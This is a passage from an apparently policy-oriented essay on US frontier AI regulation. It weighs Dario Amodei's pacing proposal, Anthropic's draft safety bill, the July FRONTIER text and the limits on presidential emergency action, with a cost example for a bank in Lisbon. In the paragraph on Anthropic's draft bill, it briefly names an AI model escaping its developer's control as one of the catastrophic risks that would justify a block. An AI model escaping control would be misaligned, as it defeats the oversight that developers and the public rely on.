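Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal the government could block risky training, and a laboratory would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

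This plan is better for foreign customers than the June order because most of it applies before a model goes on sale. If officials stop a training run, no hospital loses a tool it already uses. The 60 to 90 days would limit how a laboratory uses its own model and need not delay sales. Under the plan, evaluators already working at Anthropic could also have examined Amazon's finding with Anthropic's engineers on the afternoon of 12 June, instead of relying on a series of phone calls. The plan would not help with a danger that testers missed, so the government would still need some power to act after release.

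Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that David Sacks, the presidential adviser, had called the plan "regulatory capture". The term means that companies get regulators to serve their interests, for example through rules that only large firms can afford to follow. The objection deserves an answer, because Anthropic can pay for assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up can.

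Anthropic's lobbying gives Sacks some support. In October the company confirmed that it had been circulating a draft bill among lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the draft would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Laboratories could pay their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results. Buyers would find such a narrow power easy to predict. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today, and that Anthropic put its business interests first.

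Congress can limit the harm to smaller companies by exempting them. The July FRONTIER text requires continuous independent assessment only of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A start-up would face lighter duties. The present system, with its secret framework, arguably favours large companies more than the FRONTIER text would.

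### Whether a law could bind the President

A new law might not stop a determined President from acting. Trump's June executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement, and ten days later Commerce relied on other powers. Trahan's summary describes the July bill as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick's stated reason for Commerce's action was that foreign military intelligence might get the models. A future Secretary could give the same reason and use export law instead of the bill's procedure. The Center for American Progress therefore wants disclosure and court review to apply whichever power the government uses. Congress would probably have to amend the export control law to do that.

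A President can also claim emergency powers and act before the courts can rule. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled against the seizure in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, and Truman gave the mills back. That was fast for such an important case, but an eight-week wait would have kept a model's customers offline three times as long as they were in June.

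The administration prefers to avoid statutes. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the Vice President spoke in September of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A White House group called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A public deadline is easier to plan around than the secret framework, but the White House can change it at any time.

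Courts and deadlines can still make sudden changes harder for officials. Under the July bill, a Secretary who wanted to repeat the June order would have to write down the reasons, send them to Congress within three days and defend them at a hearing if the developer asked for one. Once the order lapsed, the Secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts. These requirements give officials a reason to check the evidence first or choose a narrower restriction. The Secretary could get around some of these steps, but people would notice.

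The law could change a customer's decision even if it prevented only some cutoffs. If the bank in Lisbon has no fallback and faces a 10% yearly chance of permanently losing the American model, preventing one in five such cutoffs would lower the risk to 8%, which is just low enough to make the American model the better choice again.
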